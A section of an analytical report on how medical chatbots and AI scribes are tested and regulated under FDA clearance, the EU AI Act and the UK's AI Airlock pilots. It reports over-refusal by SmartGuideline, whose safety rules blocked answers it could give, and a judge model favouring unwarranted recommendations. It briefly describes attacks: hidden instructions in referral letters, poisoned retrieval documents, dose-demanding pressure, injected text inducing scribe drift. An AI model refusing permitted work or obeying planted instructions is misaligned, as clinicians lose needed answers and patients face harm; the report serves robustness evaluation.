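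The design limits the mistakes a language model could make. Fixed rules, rather than the conversational part, calculate the dose from the clinician's plan. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Innolitics points out that the main danger is the conversational part passing on the wrong facts. If it records a blood sugar of 115 as 150, or misses a remark about feeling shaky, the rules will run correctly but on wrong or incomplete data.

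Low blood sugar can cause confusion and slurred speech, so the patients who most need the software to understand them may be the hardest to understand. A robustness test could have people give the same readings and symptoms in many different ways, including with slurred speech and mid-sentence corrections. It could then compare what the software records with what they meant.

The clearance also lets UpDoc make certain changes without a new application, under a predetermined change control plan. These include adding languages such as Spanish and Mandarin and new ways to enter data. Updated software must pass all its automated tests, keep the same fixed dosing logic and copy imported values exactly. These requirements are strong for a calculator, but passing every test means much less for a conversation in a new language unless the tests include many of the ways patients actually speak. The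 plan does not list replacing a language model among the permitted changes. UpDoc would have to apply to the FDA again if such a replacement could significantly affect safety.

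## European Union law and the United Kingdom's trial programme for medical AI

The FDA is still asking whether to expect robustness tests, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes robustness a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These will include many medical devices from August 2028. The United Kingdom has no equivalent law. Its regulator has instead been running supervised trials with a few volunteer companies.

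### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It covers accidents and attacks separately.

The system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are two ways to achieve this. For a medical chatbot, the duty would presumably cover messages that contain stray spaces or repeat a friend's mistaken opinion. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

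The system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. An instruction hidden in a referral letter fits this description well. A patient who keeps demanding a dose until the chatbot provides one is harder to classify, because he is an authorised user and asks openly. His pressure might instead fall under the duty covering interaction with people, but that duty concerns errors and faults.

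Article 15 sets no failure rate and specifies no test. Its term "consistently" is also open to interpretation, because the erratic and the consistent system in the example of repeated runs would both have steady accuracy over their lifecycles. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods to fill this gap. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in the separate provisions for general-purpose AI models.

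### Two sets of rules for one device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks, provide clinical evidence and design software to perform repeatably and reliably in its intended use. The AI Act adds requirements specific to AI. It generally classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess that device. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment.

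The outside assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to check products before sale. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, says a single procedure will cover both sets of rules. It warns that existing bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act, and says legislators did little for almost two years to enable national designation procedures. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives generative AI its own code in the list that bodies must use when they apply for designation.

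A manufacturer will have to document its testing in a technical file that also covers the device rules. The contents listed in Annex IV of the Act include the validation procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, the cybersecurity measures, and dated and signed test reports. The instructions for use must state the accuracy level and, under Article 13, the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer has tested. Manufacturers can build the AI-specific work into their existing risk and quality management systems.

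A hospital could learn much more from these documents than from the public record of UpDoc. However, the technical file goes to assessors and authorities, and the Act does not require the manufacturer to publish it. It is unclear whether the manufacturer of any language-model device already on the EU market has published robustness evidence. A company could have tested its device thoroughly without making the results public.

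### The date for medical devices

The high-risk duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The amendment attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time. For a separate list of high-risk uses, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027. That list includes emergency patient triage, so the earlier date may apply to a chatbot sold for that purpose.

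A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a device model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company could therefore release a chatbot in July 2028 and sell it for years without meeting Article 15, and it would have a reason to avoid major improvements. Replacing the foundation model would probably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether an update that the foundation model's developer makes without telling the manufacturer would count. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could matter for public hospitals.

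Article 15 might also apply to devices only in part. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws, including the device rules, offer at least as much protection as the AI Act, and it may then limit Articles 9 to 15 of the Act accordingly. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further by making the device rules the primary framework.

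MedTech Europe (2026), the device makers' trade association, lobbied for a single route to compliance through the device regulations. It complained that industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical technology did not. Avoiding duplicate paperwork is reasonable, but the device regulations' general requirement for reliable software is a poor substitute for a duty that explicitly covers inputs designed to make a model fail.

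### The AI Airlock pilot

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, runs a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock. In a sandbox, companies test products under a regulator's supervision so that both can learn where existing rules do not fit. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), about 40 companies and institutions applied in autumn 2024. The agency shortlisted nine and accepted five, one of which became insolvent. The other four finished in March 2025.

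Three of the four products used a language model. The most relevant here is AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions by retrieving passages from British clinical guidelines and drug references. The regulatory question was whether retrieval could control two risks that existing standards hardly address: hallucinations (plausible but false or unsupported statements) and answers that vary between identical runs.

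AutoMedica ran the tests itself. Doctors checked answers without knowing whether they came from SmartGuideline or from GPT-4o, the comparison model.

| Version tested | System | Answers | Hallucinations | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Early prototype | GPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later version | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
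| Later version | GPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

Zero hallucinations in 436 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, by the rule of three. The comparison also makes GPT-4o look more dangerous than it was, because only seven of its 23 faulty answers contained a factual error. The others had problems such as a wrong source, or correct information that the underlying guideline did not support. A difference of seven to zero is still unlikely to be chance, so retrieval probably did reduce factual errors.

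The prototype's strict safety rules often stopped it from answering even when it had the necessary information, a form of over-refusal. In the later version, rewording a question could still prevent an answer. SmartGuideline answered when asked about the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, but not when asked for the "referral criteria".

AutoMedica then scored each system's risk by multiplying likelihood by severity, and reported 2 for SmartGuideline and 9 for GPT-4o. This calculation is hard to defend. AutoMedica gave SmartGuideline's hallucinations the lowest severity because none had occurred, but an error's rarity does not reduce the harm it does when it happens. If a hallucination had the same severity for both systems, SmartGuideline's score would be 6. AutoMedica also assumed that a missing answer carries no clinical risk, although a busy doctor might rely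 on memory instead.

To measure variation, AutoMedica sent each of 1,000 questions ten times. The answers scored 0.58 on BLEU, a measure of shared short phrases that gives 1 for identical texts. Their wording therefore varied, which contradicts the MHRA's summary that the outputs were "deterministic". Their similarity in meaning was 94% or 97%, depending on the measure, but as with *CLINIC*'s scores, high similarity does not rule out contradictory advice. Clinicians could have checked for this by reading the least similar answers to each question.

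In another pilot project, Philips Healthcare had a language model score summaries of radiology reports, and two radiologists then judged its scores. The radiologists disagreed with 25% of the model's scores for accuracy and 35% for completeness. The model also gave higher scores to summaries that recommended further action, even when the recommendation was inappropriate. The MHRA concluded that using one model to check another can reinforce errors, and called for independent validation standards.

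From the SmartGuideline case, the agency concluded that official guidance should encourage retrieval and emphasise monitoring after release, because tests before release may miss rare hallucinations. Both conclusions are sensible, but the evidence for retrieval is narrow. The test questions came from the same kinds of guidance that SmartGuideline searches. None of the tests involved an attack, although a poisoned document in the library could make retrieval a weakness.

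At an expert workshop during the pilot, some participants suggested sorting uses of language models into "no-go", "caution" and "safe" zones, and put "patient engagement" in the safe zone. That may be right for appointment reminders, but the results on emergency triage and suicide risk show that it would be wrong for a chatbot that patients ask about symptoms.

### A medical scribe in simulated and real consultations

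The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) lists 51 applications and seven participants. One participant was TORTUS, an AI scribe that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It is sold in the UK as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, so its maker certified it without outside assessment.

TORTUS AI wrote an account of the trial for the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The company wanted to know how often the scribe goes beyond documentation into clinical decisions. It split each note into short pieces and looked for any not supported by the conversation or the clinician's typed background information. It then used GPT-5.2 to judge whether each unsupported piece could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. The company called this "drift". In one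 example, the note recorded advice the clinician had not given, which was to seek help if symptoms got worse.

The company tested two safeguards. The Shell checks evidence and removes or revises unsupported statements, and the Context Guardrail screens the text that clinicians type in. The company added text intended to cause drift to the simulated consultations. It processed the real consultations in the background under each combination of safeguards, without affecting care. The table shows the share of notes with any drift.

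| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked well in both settings. The Context Guardrail had a statistically significant effect only in simulation. In real consultations it appeared to lower the rate from 39% to 30%, but the 30% may be a misprint. The company lists a standard deviation of 0.49 for that figure, which corresponds to a rate of about 40% for a yes-or-no result, and the average share of drifting text hardly changed.

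The MHRA takes this as a warning that developers who rely on adversarial tests may prepare for rare conditions and miss everyday variation. That is fair, but the real consultations can't show whether the guardrail stops attacks, because clinicians typed background information in only 15% of them and the company believes they rarely try to manipulate the scribe. The simulation was not a demanding test either. Some of the published examples of added text are ordinary clinical remarks, and the amount of drift did not differ significantly between the kinds of text. Much of the 56% may therefore come from the scribe's usual tendency to invent details.

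The averages also make the notes look much safer than they are. With both safeguards on, the conversation or the typed background supported an average of 98.9% of each real note, but one note in five still contained an unsupported statement that might affect care. Clinicians are supposed to catch these statements before saving the note. Workshop participants expected clinicians to check less carefully as they come to trust a product, so the MHRA recommends monitoring the quality of human review over time. Review time and the amount of editing could be indirect signs of that quality.

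The company did not propose a limit above which drift would be unacceptable or would move the scribe into a higher device class. Members of the programme's expert committee suggested combining the frequency of errors with their severity and comparing the result with clinicians' mistakes.

The second phase also included Nu, a health coach chatbot from the company Numan, but only for discussion in workshops. Participants doubted that a disclaimer would keep a chatbot that interpreted users' blood tests out of medical regulation. The AI in Mental Health Airlock may test conversational products more directly. It opened for applications on 23 November 2026, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page.

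### A duty without a test, and tests without a duty

EU law will eventually oblige every manufacturer of a high-risk device to address robustness. Its weakness is that each manufacturer and its notified body must decide what "appropriate" means. Two notified bodies could accept very different evidence for similar chatbots, at least until technical standards are available.

The Airlock has the opposite weakness. It has produced detailed methods and revealed a difference between simulated and real use that regulators could not have predicted when writing a rule. But the companies volunteered, ran the tests themselves and did not have to meet a pass mark. UK manufacturers still have general duties under device law, but the Airlock does not add a duty for makers of rival scribes to measure drift.

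The two approaches could work well together. The AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based (text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, 2026), so British manufacturers that sell there will need evidence for Article 15 too. A notified body could ask the manufacturer of a scribe for the same comparison of real consultations with and without safeguards. The notified body would still have to decide whether drift in one note out of five is acceptable.

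Singapore has taken a third approach by publishing voluntary testing guidance for applications in any industry. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) sets out tests for five risks: inaccuracy, bias, undesirable content, leaked data and adversarial prompts. The tester first checks the output of the whole application, then tests components such as filters, the system prompt and the retrieval step to find the cause of a failure. For the question about referral criteria that SmartGuideline left unanswered, testing the components could show whether the search missed the right passage or the safety rules blocked a good answer.

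The kit also includes tests for over-cautious replies, but none of its recommended benchmarks are for medicine. IMDA rejects a universal pass mark, so each organisation has to set its own threshold.
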